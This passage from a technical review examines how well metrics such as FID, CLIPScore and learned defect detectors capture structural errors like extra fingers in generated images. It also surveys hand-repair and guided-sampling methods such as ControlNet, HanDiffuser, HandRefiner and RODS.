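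Rare errors have little effect on FID because it squares the average shift. If a share p of the images have an error that shifts the feature by d, the first term is p² · d². An error in 10 per cent of images therefore adds a hundredth as much to this term as the same error in every image. Opposite errors can also cancel out in the mean. If 5 per cent of the hands had an extra finger and 5 per cent lacked one, with equal and opposite effects on the feature, the mean would stay at 10 and FID would be about 0.0006.

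FID also uses only the means and covariances of the features. *The Fault in Our Metrics* (2026) illustrates this with a normal distribution and a uniform one between −√3 and √3. Both have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so the FID distance between them is zero, even though only the normal distribution has tails.

*What FID Hides* (2026) shows this weakness with a program that adjusted 512 images of random noise until their feature statistics matched those of ImageNet photographs. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, better than the 58.6 for 512 real photographs kept aside. The real photographs scored so badly because the sample was small. According to *MIND* (2026), researchers usually use 10,000 or 50,000 images, and even then they can lower FID without visibly changing the pictures.

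### What the features respond to

Inception-v3 probably did not learn to count fingers, because no two of the ImageNet classes it was trained to distinguish differ in the number of fingers on a hand. It also averages each feature over an 8 by 8 grid of positions, so a change at only one position is divided by 64 before the score is calculated.

Older experiments suggest that such networks rely more on surface texture than on shape. In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the surface, about 96 per cent of people's answers matched the shape, compared with about 22 per cent for ResNet-50, a standard classifier trained on ImageNet.

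In 2022, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues showed that FID depends heavily on ImageNet classes, even for pictures of faces, though ImageNet has no class for faces. They improved FID scores without improving the images by selecting generated images whose predicted classes matched those of the real photographs. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) also cites a 2023 study by Stein and colleagues, in which FID gave diffusion models' faces worse ratings than people did.

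*Evaluating Generative Models via One-Dimensional Code Distributions* takes nearly the opposite view of texture, arguing that training for recognition teaches a network to ignore differences in texture, sharpness and local coherence. Both accounts can be true if a classifier keeps textures that distinguish classes, such as elephant skin and cat fur, and discards variation within a class. On either account, a sixth finger with normal skin would barely change the network's features.

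Some researchers get better features by replacing Inception-v3 with DINOv2, a newer network trained without class labels. This solves only part of the problem because the comparison still uses only means and covariances. *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset* (2026) found that even with DINOv2 features, the choice of real images influenced how well the score tracked image quality.

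CLIPScore, which Hessel and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures how well an image matches its text. CLIP turns the image and the text into lists of numbers, v and c, and the score is

CLIPScore = 2.5 · max(cos(v, c), 0)

where cos(v, c) is close to 1 if the two lists point in nearly the same direction. A six-fingered hand matches the prompt "a hand" about as well as a five-fingered one. Adding "with five fingers" to the prompt would help only if CLIP could count, and in 2023 Paiss and colleagues found that it often failed to match pictures to captions with the right number.

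### Counting shapes, objects and fingers

Fu and colleagues tested directly whether such scores reflect wrong counts. They trained generators on three datasets, together called CountHalluSet, in which every image follows a counting rule:

- ToyShape has 30,000 images of white triangles, squares and pentagons on black. Each image contains at least one shape and no more than one of each kind.
- SimObject has 30,000 computer-rendered scenes of mugs, apples and clocks on a wooden table, with the same rule.
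- RealHand contains the 5,050 photographs of five-fingered hands described earlier.

For the first two datasets, a network counted the objects in every generated image. For hands, Fu and colleagues used the two networks described earlier, one to reject unclear hands and one to count the fingertips in the rest. Three people checked 500 images and found that the first network was over 96 per cent accurate and the second over 99 per cent.

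A hand with two thumbs and three fingers passes this check, as does one with five middle fingers and no thumb, so the measured rates include only hands with the wrong number of digits.

The researchers compared two fast samplers with the original 1,000-step method. The first-order sampler uses one noise estimate for each large step, while the second-order sampler uses an extra estimate to follow the path more accurately. All figures in the table are percentages. The last column shows the percentage of hands with a wrong count, among hands clear enough to count.

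| Sampler | Steps | Shapes: wrong count | Objects: wrong count | Hands: wrong count | Hands: too unclear | Clear hands with a wrong count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | 25 | 3.47 | 9.95 | 12.95 | 18.06 | 15.8 |
| First-order | 50 | 2.79 | 9.27 | 13.85 | 12.51 | 15.8 |
| First-order | 100 | 2.32 | 8.90 | 14.55 | 10.63 | 16.3 |
| Second-order | 25 | 3.81 | 8.19 | 14.48 | 9.33 | 16.0 |
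| Second-order | 50 | 2.86 | 7.95 | 15.99 | 7.22 | 17.2 |
| Second-order | 100 | 2.24 | 7.89 | 15.43 | 8.94 | 16.9 |
| Original | 1,000 | 0.64 | 4.99 | 10.75 | 2.39 | 11.0 |

With the first-order sampler, going from 25 to 100 steps made hands clearer but did not make the number of fingers more accurate. The share of unclear hands fell from 18.06 to 10.63 per cent, while the share with the wrong number of fingers rose from 12.95 to 14.55 per cent. About three quarters of that rise occurred because more hands were clear enough to count. For shapes and objects, extra steps reduced wrong counts with both samplers.

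The original sampler had the fewest errors of every kind. It takes many more steps than the fast samplers and, unlike them, adds fresh noise at each step. The experiment does not show which difference matters.

Fu and colleagues also tried starting from heavily noised training images instead of pure noise. At 25 steps with the first-order sampler, this reduced the rate of wrong counts from 3.47 to 2.43 per cent for shapes, but only from 12.95 to 12.71 per cent for hands. Starting from pure noise therefore explains few of the wrong finger counts.

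They conclude that generators make more counting errors when the objects are more complex. Error rates do rise from shapes to objects to hands, but complexity was not the only difference. There were about six times as many images of shapes as of hands, and the shape generator worked on pixels while the other two worked on compressed codes.

### Comparing wrong counts with FID

Fu and colleagues then compared these error rates with FID and with MUSIQ, a network that predicts how people would rate the quality of a single image. The share of unclear hands rose and fell with FID, with correlations above 0.88. Wrong counts had no consistent relationship with FID, since the correlation was positive for the rendered objects and negative for hands.

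For hands, settings with a better FID usually produced more wrong counts. The paper describes the link between FID and wrong counts as weak, but its published averages for hands across the six fast settings give a strong correlation of about −0.92. The setting with the best FID (23.42), which used 50 steps with the second-order sampler, also had the highest rate of wrong counts. Six settings of one generator are a small sample, but they show that FID can be misleading in practice.

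To see whether this applied to a large released model, Fu and colleagues generated 5,050 hands with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from ten prompts. They counted a hand as wrong only if it had six or more fingers, so that hidden fingers would not count as errors. The sampler and the number of steps affected the errors in much the same way as before. FID was again closely related to the share of unclear hands but only loosely to wrong finger counts, for which one measure of correlation was positive and another, based on ranks, was negative.

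FID also failed to reflect an improvement in a generator. Simple shapes had caused fewer counting errors than hands, so Fu and colleagues trained a joint-diffusion model to generate each hand together with its mask, a plain silhouette showing which pixels belong to the hand. Software extracted the masks from the training photographs. The model removes noise from the encoded versions of both pictures at once, so it can use the silhouette to get the number of fingers right.

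| Sampler and steps | Model | Wrong count | Too unclear | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, 25 | Ordinary | 12.95% | 18.06% | 29.86 |
| First-order, 25 | Joint | 11.41% | 2.94% | 37.69 |
| First-order, 100 | Ordinary | 14.55% | 10.63% | 25.21 |
| First-order, 100 | Joint | 10.51% | 2.29% | 34.68 |
| Second-order, 50 | Ordinary | 15.99% | 7.22% | 23.42 |
| Second-order, 50 | Joint | 9.66% | 4.63% | 32.07 |

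Both kinds of error fell at every setting, but FID got worse. FID had closely tracked unclear hands across the settings of one model, but it did not when two models were compared. FID may still have detected a real loss, such as less varied or less natural skin. Fu and colleagues suggest that learning two pictures at once from a small dataset made the network worse at rendering the photograph.

The joint model also trained for 120,000 steps, against 80,000 for the ordinary one, so some of its advantage may come from longer training. Results were mixed with a larger model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, which the researchers adapted to hands before training only its input and output layers to handle masks. With the first-order sampler, wrong counts fell from 33.6 to 28.4 per cent at 25 sampling steps but rose from 36.3 to 41.5 per cent at 100. Unclear hands became more common at both settings.

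### Detectors trained on marked defects

Fingertip counters work only for hands. To find other defects, researchers ask people to mark them in generated images and then train a network to find similar ones.

*Perceptual Artifacts Localization for Image Synthesis Tasks* (2023) introduced the PAL4VST dataset, whose training images have masks that outline each defect pixel by pixel. The network trained on them produces a Perceptual Artifacts Ratio, the share of an image's area that it marks as defective. Like FID, this ratio gives small errors little weight. A sixth finger 30 pixels wide and 120 long covers only 0.3 per cent of a 1024 by 1024 image.

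*Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes how annotators of the RichHF-18K dataset clicked on defects instead of outlining them. Each click represents a disc with a radius of one twentieth of the image's height, or about 51 pixels in an image 1024 pixels high. This is precise enough to locate a bad hand but often not a particular finger. Annotators also rated plausibility, match to the prompt, beauty and overall quality on five-point scales. According to *ImageDoctor* (2025), 27 people annotated the dataset's roughly 18,000 images.

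*Unveiling Perceptual Artifacts* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer dataset, X-AIGD, for which 12 people outlined defects in images from 13 generators, including FLUX.1-dev and Stable Diffusion 3.5. Three annotators examined each image in turn, so that later ones could add defects the earlier ones had missed. This produced 3,035 usable annotated images covering seven kinds of defect. A detector trained on these images found some kinds much more reliably than others.

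| Kind of defect | Marked area that the detector found | Flagged area that was really marked |
|---|---|---|
| Symbols, such as letters | 54.2% | 43.8% |
| Edges and shapes | 50.1% | 32.8% |
| Structure of objects | 23.5% | 19.9% |
| Textures | 9.1% | 17.7% |
| Colour | 2.5% | 10.9% |
| Common sense | 2.2% | 11.3% |
| Physics, such as reflections | 0.3% | 2.9% |

The detector could find distorted letters but had trouble detecting misspelled words made of well-formed letters. It also tended to flag certain objects, such as horses, whether or not their structure was wrong. A count based on this detector would miss nearly all physical errors and count many correct horses as errors.

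Detectors that only decide whether an image is real or generated are no substitute for counting structural errors. Xiao and colleagues found that seven such detectors did not consistently do better on images with visible defects. The most accurate one classified 82.5 per cent of images correctly, but the regions it relied on had little overlap with the marked defects, so it must have used other traces of the generator. Such detectors are also becoming less reliable on new generators, as *A Benchmark Dataset for MLLM-Generated Image Detection* (2026) reports for GPT Image 2 and Nano Banana 2.

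### Accuracy and agreement across datasets

*ArtifactLens* (Burgess, Abdal and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors on five datasets of defects in human bodies. In four of them, annotators drew boxes around the defects. In the fifth, MagicBench (2025), the labels apply to whole images. It is the newest and largest of the five, with about 184,000 images from generators such as FLUX.1 and Midjourney 6.1.

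To measure how much people agree, the team asked ten people whether the hands in 600 images had defects. The average Cohen's kappa between pairs of people was 0.64, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. If defective and normal hands were equally common, a kappa of 0.64 would mean that two people gave the same answer on about 82 per cent of images. People disagreed most about hands that were small, blurred, partly hidden or drawn in an artistic style. The ten people's majority vote found only 62 per cent of the hand defects recorded in the datasets.

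The table shows how well automatic detectors reproduced the datasets' labels for the whole body. Precision is the share of flagged images that had a defect, and recall is the share of defective images that the detector flagged.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HADM, trained on marked defects | 77.3% | 75.9% | 0.76 |
| MagicAssessor, trained on MagicBench | 80.8% | 72.0% | 0.75 |
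| GPT-4o, simple instruction | 80.7% | 13.5% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, simple instruction | 81.7% | 43.5% | 0.56 |
| GPT-4o with ArtifactLens | 76.6% | 86.5% | 0.80 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with ArtifactLens | 75.5% | 90.6% | 0.82 |

HADM's F1 score was 0.87 on the dataset it was trained on but 0.61 on another, perhaps because the images and labelling rules differed. The vision-language models GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed most defects when they received only a list of what to look for. GPT-5's results were close to GPT-4o's.

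ArtifactLens, proposed by Burgess and colleagues, leaves the vision-language model unchanged. It prompts the model separately for each kind of defect, zooms in on the relevant part of the picture, and provides ten similar images with their correct labels. It also tests different instructions and keeps those that work best. With only 400 labelled training examples, it still reached an F1 of 0.74.

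These F1 scores look better than they are, because about two thirds of the images in the datasets have defects. F1 is 2PR / (P + R), where P is precision and R is recall. A program that called every image defective would have a precision of about 0.67 and a recall of 1, giving an F1 of 0.80. With Gemini, ArtifactLens scores only slightly higher. Given the share of defective images, its precision and recall imply that it flags well over half of the images without defects.

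False alarms matter more as generators improve. If a share p of images is defective, and a detector flags a share r of the defective images and f of the others, then

flagged share = p · r + (1 − p) · f

With a simple instruction, Gemini 2.5 Pro appears to catch about 44 per cent of defective images (r) and wrongly flag about 20 per cent of sound ones (f). If 5 per cent of a generator's images were defective, this detector would flag about 21 per cent of all the images, and nine out of ten of those would be fine.

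A detector with low recall instead undercounts errors. Razin and colleagues' GPT-based auditor flagged none of 100 SDXL images. If it missed as large a share of defects as GPT-4o did here, the true defect rate could be as high as about 27 per cent.

ArtifactLens was also much less accurate on defects outside the human body, with F1 scores of 0.68 for animals, 0.53 for impossible interactions between objects and 0.40 for misshapen objects. Functional defects, such as the slack guitar strings that Kamali and colleagues describe, are therefore among the hardest to count automatically, and they are also among the hardest for people to notice.

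### Vision-language models as judges

A judge of generated images has to report what a picture shows, even when it is unusual. Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Vision Language Models are Biased* with pictures of 91 well-known animals, each with an extra leg. Five leading models of the time, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, counted the legs correctly only 2 per cent of the time. They had made no mistakes on ordinary pictures of such subjects.

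The same thing happened with altered logos, flags and game boards. Across all seven kinds of picture in the study, the models were right 17 per cent of the time, and 76 per cent of the time they gave the answer that would normally be correct. Telling them to check again or to rely only on the image barely helped. Removing the background raised accuracy to 38 per cent, which suggests that recognising a familiar scene made the models more likely to give the usual answer.

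The models' image-processing parts apparently encoded the extra legs, but the models did not use this information in their answers. Vo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the output of those parts, and it identified the number of legs with 95 per cent accuracy.

Similar errors occur with fingers. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examined the internal activity of a model that answered "5" for a picture of a hand with six fingers. The visual concept of a hand activated the number five, and the researchers found no internal feature that represented six. They could not tell whether the image-processing part had failed to register the sixth finger or the rest of the model had not used that information. In an example from *CDH-Bench* (2026), a model considered that a hand might have six fingers but wavered and gave the wrong answer.

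Newer models do better, but they still often give the usual number instead of the number shown. *CounterCount* (Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on 554 pairs of pictures, such as a normal rabbit and one with four ears. In a multiple-choice test where guessing gives 25 per cent, average accuracy was 91.6 per cent on the normal pictures and 49.5 per cent on the altered ones. In more than three quarters of the errors on altered pictures, the model chose the usual number. The majority answer of 25 people, who saw each picture for a few seconds, was correct 97.5 per cent of the time.

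The models were more likely to overlook a missing part than an extra one. When the picture showed fewer parts than usual, they gave the usual number 64 to 67 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 36 per cent when it showed more. If this also applies to hands, an automatic count will undercount missing fingers more than extra ones.

Warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised accuracy by only about 4 points, as did letting four of the models reason before answering. The two commercial models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Sonnet 5, were not their developers' strongest, so the best models of late 2026 may do better.

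The strongest recent models are good at simple visual questions but not fully reliable. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people. The best five answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. Across all the models, errors of visual perception caused 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and miscounted objects alone caused 23 per cent. These shares are approximate because a language model classified the errors, though a second model produced a similar figure for perception errors, 72 per cent.

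More than half of the counting errors were near misses, such as being off by one, which is the difference between a normal hand and one with six fingers. Partly hidden objects were another recurring problem. More reasoning did little to help with visual tasks. It raised the share that Gemini 4 Carbon solved consistently by only 3 points, compared with 42 points for mathematical tasks.

In Kelly and colleagues' test, only 8 per cent of the wrong answers were correct for the familiar version of the question, a far smaller share than in *CounterCount*. *CounterCount* is the better guide to how a model would respond to a six-fingered hand, because such a hand contradicts a familiar pattern and most of Kelly and colleagues' pictures did not. Neither test required models to look for defects that a generator had made by accident.

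*Towards Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences* (2026) compared Gemini 3 Pro's judgements with those of eleven human raters. Gemini and the raters gave the same answer 82 per cent of the time, about as often as two people might agree on hands. The raters found anatomical defects in 45.2 per cent of FLUX images, and Gemini found them in 41.7 per cent. After FLUX was given extra training to improve its anatomy, the figures were 26.8 and 28.9 per cent. The defect rate therefore fell by about 18 percentage points according to the raters, but only 13 according to Gemini.

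## Giving the generator skeletons, depth maps and masks

To prevent errors such as extra fingers, researchers have tried supplying the hand's shape separately, so that the generator only has to render the surface. The shape can be a skeleton (the joints and the lines between them), a depth map (the distance of each point from the camera) or a mask (the pixels that an object covers). Some systems apply the same idea to text by drawing the requested letters in an ordinary font.

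### Adding a shape to the input

Zhang, Rao and Agrawala (2023), in *Adding Conditional Control to Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, introduced ControlNet, which lets Stable Diffusion follow an extra picture such as a skeleton, depth map or outline. They froze the original generator, copied the half of its network that takes in the image, and trained only the copy. A small additional network converts the extra picture into a grid that matches the image code. For each copied block of the network, the calculation is

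y = F(x) + Z₂(F′(x + Z₁(c)))

Here x is the input to the block, c is the encoded shape, F is the frozen block and F′ is its trainable copy. Z₁ and Z₂ are simple layers whose weights all start at zero, so at first y = F(x) and the generator works as before. Training can still change Z₂, because the gradient for a weight depends on the layer's input, which is not zero. Once Z₂ has changed, Z₁ can learn too. Zhang and colleagues found that image quality stayed high throughout training and the network began to follow the shape quite suddenly, usually within 10,000 steps.

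Their measurements cover scene layouts, not hands. They gave ControlNet maps marking areas such as road, wall and sky, then used software to identify these areas in the generated images. The overlap with the requested layout was 0.35 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.31 for an earlier latent diffusion model. The same software scored only 0.58 on the real photographs, so 0.58 is a fairer benchmark than 1, but ControlNet clearly did not follow every boundary.

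### Predicting a three-dimensional hand

A skeleton is useful only if somebody has one. Narasimhaswamy, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2024), in *HanDiffuser*, generate the hand's shape from the prompt. They use MANO, a widely used mathematical model of the hand:

V = M(θ, β, s)

The 48 numbers in θ set the rotations of the joints, the 10 numbers in β set the hand's shape, and s specifies whether it is a left or a right hand. The result, V, is a surface made of 778 points in three dimensions. Changing θ and β moves these points but never adds a finger, so every MANO hand has five fingers.

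However, MANO's rotations can also describe an impossible pose, such as a thumb bent backwards through the palm. *DigitCode* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) points out that nothing in such parameters marks a pose as anatomically valid.

HanDiffuser produces an image in four steps:

1. A diffusion model turns random numbers into body and hand parameters that suit the prompt.
2. The program calculates the hand surfaces and joints, chooses a camera position that keeps the hands reasonably visible, and works out where each joint falls in the picture.
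3. An encoder turns the joint positions, joint rotations and surface points into vectors and adds them to those of the prompt.
4. A specially trained version of Stable Diffusion draws the image from the combined vectors.

Narasimhaswamy and colleagues collected 930,000 captioned images and set aside 30,000 for testing. They compared HanDiffuser with ordinary Stable Diffusion, with a version of Stable Diffusion further trained on their images, and with a ControlNet given the skeletons from the real test images. The table shows FID for cropped hands, where lower is better, and the average confidence of a hand detector.

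| Method | FID of hands | Detector confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 34.4 | 0.887 |
| Stable Diffusion, further trained | 31.2 | 0.913 |
| ControlNet with real skeletons | 28.1 | 0.969 |
| HanDiffuser | 27.6 | 0.978 |

Further training alone, without any explicit hand shape, achieved almost half of the improvement in FID. The test is also in some doubt because the drawing stage may have been trained on the test images. One passage of the paper says that this training used all 930,000 images, which would include the test images, but another says it used about 900,000.

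People's ratings are easier to interpret than FID, which barely changes when finger counts are wrong. Thirty-five participants rated the hands in images from 20 prompts. They rated 55 per cent of HanDiffuser's results good or excellent, compared with 27 per cent for the further trained Stable Diffusion. But only "excellent" meant no visible mistakes, and it made up 18 per cent of HanDiffuser's ratings and 6 per cent of the other model's.

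### Redrawing a bad hand

Lu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *HandRefiner*, repair hands in finished images. Their method uses inpainting, which means redrawing one region of a picture while leaving the rest alone:

1. A detector finds the hands, and the program makes a mask that covers them.
2. Mesh Graphormer, a network trained on normal hands, fits a three-dimensional hand to each malformed one.
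3. The program converts the fitted hand into a depth map.
4. Stable Diffusion redraws the masked region from noise, while a ControlNet makes it follow the depth map.

At each step except the last, the program combines the new hand with the old picture:

xₜ₋₁ = m · x_new + (1 − m) · x_old

The mask m is 1 in the hand region and 0 elsewhere, and x_old is the original picture with that step's amount of noise added. The last step omits the mask so that the new hand blends into the wrist.

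Lu, Xu and colleagues trained their ControlNet on computer-made hands, which have few wrinkles. At low strength, it mainly changed the shape of the hand, but at high strength it also made the skin unnaturally smooth. They chose a strength of 0.55 after examining 200 repaired images by eye.

For their tests, they generated 12,000 images with prompts based on HaGRID, a collection of photographs of people making common gestures. They also compared cropped hands with the close-up hand photographs in FreiHAND. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2025) later repeated both tests in *3D Hand Mesh-Guided AI-Generated Malformed Hand Refinement with Hand Pose Transformation* and added their own method, which replaces the depth map with a picture of the fitted hand surface. This picture shows more clearly whether the palm or the back of the hand faces the viewer.

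| FID test | No repair | HandRefiner | Surface-guided method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole images, original test | 77.6 | 74.1 | – |
| Whole images, repeated test | 81.6 | 80.7 | 80.1 |
| Cropped hands, original test | 158.3 | 147.5 | – |
| Cropped hands, repeated test | 130.1 | 126.8 | 125.8 |

HandRefiner's gain on cropped hands was 10.8 points in the original test but only 3.3 in the repeated one. The original figure may still be correct, since the two teams generated different images and may have cropped the hands differently, but the gain evidently depends on the set-up. The newer method beats HandRefiner by about one point.

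The strongest evidence for HandRefiner is a survey in which 50 people compared 100 images with their repaired versions and chose the one with more realistic hands, or "neither". The repaired version received a majority of the votes for 70 images and was the most common answer for 84.

Later methods try to avoid a second pass. *HanDrawer* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) feeds the points of a MANO hand into the generator while it draws the whole picture, and adds a training penalty for errors in the hand region. *MGHanD* (2025) leaves the generator's weights unchanged and uses a second network, trained on real hands, to steer sampling inside a hand mask.

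Gu and colleagues want to repair individual fingers, whereas existing methods redraw the whole hand even if only the thumb is wrong. *DigitCode* represents each finger's four bone directions with a single code, so a program can look for a faulty finger and replace its code without changing the others. A more detailed version, which also corrects each bone separately, reproduces real hand poses with an average error of 3.3 degrees, compared with 14.7 degrees for the notation it builds on. These errors measure how precisely the codes can describe a pose, not how well an image generator draws it.

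### What a hand detector's confidence measures

HandRefiner raised the detector's confidence from 0.934 to 0.944 in the gesture test. Even 0.934 is high for images that often contain malformed hands, so the detector apparently gives many of them high scores. It looks for 21 standard points on a five-fingered hand, and a hand with an extra finger can still contain all of them.

A detector's confidence also depends on the pose. Suppose it averages 0.98 on correctly drawn open palms and 0.90 on correctly drawn hands gripping an object. A generator that draws equal numbers of each would score 0.94. If it switched to 90 per cent open palms, it would score 0.972 without drawing either pose better. That increase of 0.032 is three times HandRefiner's gain.

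This bias matters less for HandRefiner, which is designed to keep the original pose, than for HanDiffuser, which generates both the pose and the camera position. Another bias puts HanDiffuser at a disadvantage. Narasimhaswamy and colleagues note that the detector cannot find the worst hands, so the averages for ordinary Stable Diffusion leave them out. The averages for HanDiffuser and ControlNet can include every hand, because the intended position of each one is known.

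Measuring the distance between intended and generated joints has a similar weakness. To do this, HandRefiner fits a hand to the repaired image with the same network that supplied the original shape. Since this network nearly always fits five fingers, a sixth finger in the image may not affect the measurement.

A measure trained on hand defects does somewhat better. For *HandEval*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2025) had eight experts rate the hands in 100 images from ten generators. Their model's scores correlated with the experts' ratings at 0.67, compared with 0.52 for MUSIQ, the general quality score that Fu and colleagues used in their finger-counting study.

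### Held objects and touching hands

Most of these tests exclude the hardest hands. For the comparison with FreiHAND, HandRefiner's developers removed images with very small or intersecting hands, and they report difficulty with intertwined fingers. Feng and colleagues excluded hands hidden behind objects from their training data, and they name hidden hands and held objects as unsolved problems.

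Held objects are hard to preserve because the mask usually covers part of them. If someone is holding a pen, the repair removes the middle of the pen along with the fingers, and a depth map of an empty hand contains no information about how to restore the pen.

In *FoundHand*, Chen, Min and colleagues (2024) approach this with more data, training a generator on 10 million images from 12 collections, including many of people handling objects. The generator receives 21 joint positions for each hand, with a separate map for every joint, so it can distinguish overlapping fingers. To repair a hand, the user marks the region and draws the joints. In the examples shown, FoundHand keeps or redraws the held object where HandRefiner changes it. Chen and colleagues give no error rate for repairs, and the generator works only at 256 by 256 pixels.

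Much of the work since then generates three-dimensional hands instead of pictures. *TOUCH* (2025) predicts which parts of the hand and the object should touch, generates a rough hand pose, and adjusts it so that the fingers do not pass through the object. *JointHOI* (2026) generates the movements of two hands together with a map of their distance from the object over time. According to the paper, small errors in this distance are enough to make a hand sink into the object or float beside it. For contact between two hands, *HandX* (2026) checks whether their closest points come within a set distance.

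An image generator could draw around hands like these, which would extend HanDiffuser's approach to scenes where hands touch objects. But it would have to follow the hands' shape very closely, because a gap of a few millimetres between a finger and a cup can look wrong even if both are perfectly formed.

### Costs and wrong corrections

Each kind of structure normally needs its own ControlNet. Training one takes fairly little computing. Zhang and colleagues trained a depth version in five days on a single graphics card, using 200,000 images, and people could hardly tell its output from that of a model trained on more than 12 million. A trained ControlNet also works with other versions of Stable Diffusion that have the same internal layout, but a generator with a different layout needs a new one.

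Even a ControlNet for the right kind of structure may need more training. HandRefiner reports that the general depth version sometimes added fingers when used on hands. Further training on computer-generated hands reduced the average joint error from 17.7 to 8.6 pixels.

A repair also depends on how well a program can estimate the pose of a hand that may make no anatomical sense. Of 100 depth maps that HandRefiner derived from generated images, 97 showed a palm with five fingers, but a hand with five fingers can still be in the wrong pose. *Hand1000* (2024), which presents a rival method, says that HandRefiner fails on severely distorted hands. Feng and colleagues found that their estimator sometimes detected a second hand where there was only one, so they added two other detectors to check it.

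Supplying the shape can also reduce variety. Feng and colleagues say that HandCraft, an earlier repair method, has only two templates, an open palm and a fist. HanDiffuser can produce many more poses, but its pose model was trained on only about 450,000 of the 930,000 images, the ones where software could reliably estimate the body and hands. This probably excluded many partly hidden and unusual hands.

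Repair can damage hands that were fine. Wang, Peng and colleagues needed examples of bad hands to train their quality model, so they ran HandRefiner on photographs of real hands. They used three strengths, including the recommended 0.55, and labelled all the results as low quality. The defects included missing, extra and fused fingers. A repair program therefore needs a reliable way to decide which hands to leave alone.

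Correction can introduce errors when a person's hands differ from the template. If a user edits a portrait of someone with four or six fingers on a hand, a method based on MANO will try to draw five. HandRefiner would probably make this mistake because it tends to fit five fingers to almost any input, which also makes it useful on faulty images. Its survey images varied in gender and ethnicity, but the prompts did not ask for hands with a different number of fingers. The prompts for the FreiHAND test also left out Black people, because FreiHAND shows light-skinned hands.

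### Whether larger general models still need the help

HanDiffuser and HandRefiner were built on early versions of Stable Diffusion, so their gains are weak evidence of how much the same methods would help the best generators of late 2026. A larger model trained on more and better images might learn the structure of hands without this guidance. GPT Image 2 spells well without being given a drawing of the letters, but spelling is easier to check than anatomy, so hands may not improve as quickly.

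Some researchers already use general image generators as a source of hand shapes. In *Reactive Task-Oriented Robot-Human Handovers via Generative Hypothesis Selection* (2026), a language model describes different ways to hold an object, and an image generator draws a hand for each description. Software then fits a MANO hand to the picture. This reverses HanDiffuser's order and suggests that generated grasps are often good enough to use. But the fitted MANO hand would leave out any extra finger in the picture, so the method can work with imperfect pictures.

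There is better evidence that general models of 2025 still needed help. Wang, Peng and colleagues tested generators including FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Midjourney 6.1, and the experts' ratings ranged from poor to good. In the comparison with Gemini described earlier, raters found anatomical defects in 45 per cent of FLUX images. In August 2026, Gu and colleagues still called malformed hands the most common artefact, but they did not measure how often current generators produce them.

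Some methods help a generator without giving it a skeleton. Extra training made FLUX's anatomy more reliable, and *Hand1000* further trains a generator on just 1,000 images without an explicit hand model. A generator can also produce the structure itself. *Towards Spatially Consistent Image Generation* (2025) generates an outline, a map of surface directions and a map of object regions along with each picture, much like the joint image-and-mask model in Fu and colleagues' study. The paper shows successful examples with hands, but these do not establish how often the method succeeds.

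A fair test would give a leading 2026 generator the same prompts with and without a hand shape, and have people count the errors. If the shape made no difference, automatic repair would lose most of its purpose. Skeletons would still be useful to someone illustrating a sign-language dictionary, who needs a particular hand shape that is hard to describe in a prompt.

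## Correcting errors through feedback, sampling and checking

Some remedies apply to any kind of structure, so they can address a bicycle with three wheels or a dog with five legs, which skeletons and hand models cannot. They work by adjusting the steps that turn noise into an image, training the generator further on judgements of its images, or inspecting a finished image and redrawing it.

### Adjusting risky steps

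*RODS* changes only the sampling, so it works on an existing generator without the retraining that VSM requires. Each sampling step follows the estimated score. Where the score varies smoothly, a small error in the estimate does little harm. Where it changes abruptly, the same error can push the picture towards a wrong structure. RODS looks for abrupt changes as it samples:

1. The program calculates the score at the current noisy image.
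2. It looks for a neighbouring image, a fixed small distance away, where the score is as large as possible. A single gradient calculation gives a good enough answer.
3. It compares how quickly the size of the score changes at the two images. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the step counts as risky.
4. At a risky step, it moves the current image in the direction calculated at the neighbour. Otherwise it follows the usual direction.

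The measure of risk is

H(x) = ‖ ∇‖v(x + δ)‖ − ∇‖v(x)‖ ‖

where v is the score, x is the noisy image and δ is the small change that leads to the neighbour. A second version of RODS uses the least probable neighbour for the correction. Neither version contains any information about fingers or other structures.

To test the method, the researchers trained a generator on 11k Hands, a collection of photographs of open hands, and had lab members label 900 generated images.

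| Sampler | Faulty hands | Faults corrected | New faults | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order, 40 steps | 19.4% | – | – | 2.7 s |
| Second-order, 40 steps | 18.0% | 17.7% | 2.5% | 5.4 s |
| First-order, 200 steps | 16.9% | 18.9% | 1.4% | 13.8 s |
| RODS, 40 steps | 14.3% | 26.3% | 0.0% | 4.8 s |

RODS corrected more hands than using five times as many steps did, and took about a third of the time. It also flagged 165 of 169 faulty hands, but this is weak evidence of its accuracy, because the threshold was very low and the researchers corrected every image in such error-prone datasets. On human faces, with a higher threshold, RODS flagged 29 of 40 faulty images and improved 9, so risky steps are evidently easier to find than to repair.

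A later test found a smaller benefit. *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, which shares two authors with *RODS*, used the same hand generator with new annotators. The share of faulty hands fell from 29.3 to 25.8 per cent with one version of RODS and did not fall with the other. The 95 per cent confidence intervals overlap widely, so even the better result could be due to chance.

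### Estimating local intrinsic dimension

The same paper introduces Intrinsic Quenching, which uses a different warning sign, the image's local intrinsic dimension. This is the number of independent directions in which the image can change slightly and remain plausible. For comparison, a coin sliding on a table can move in two independent directions. A colour photograph of a hand at 128 by 128 pixels has 49,152 values, but relatively few kinds of change, such as turning the wrist or darkening the skin, turn it into another plausible photograph of a hand.

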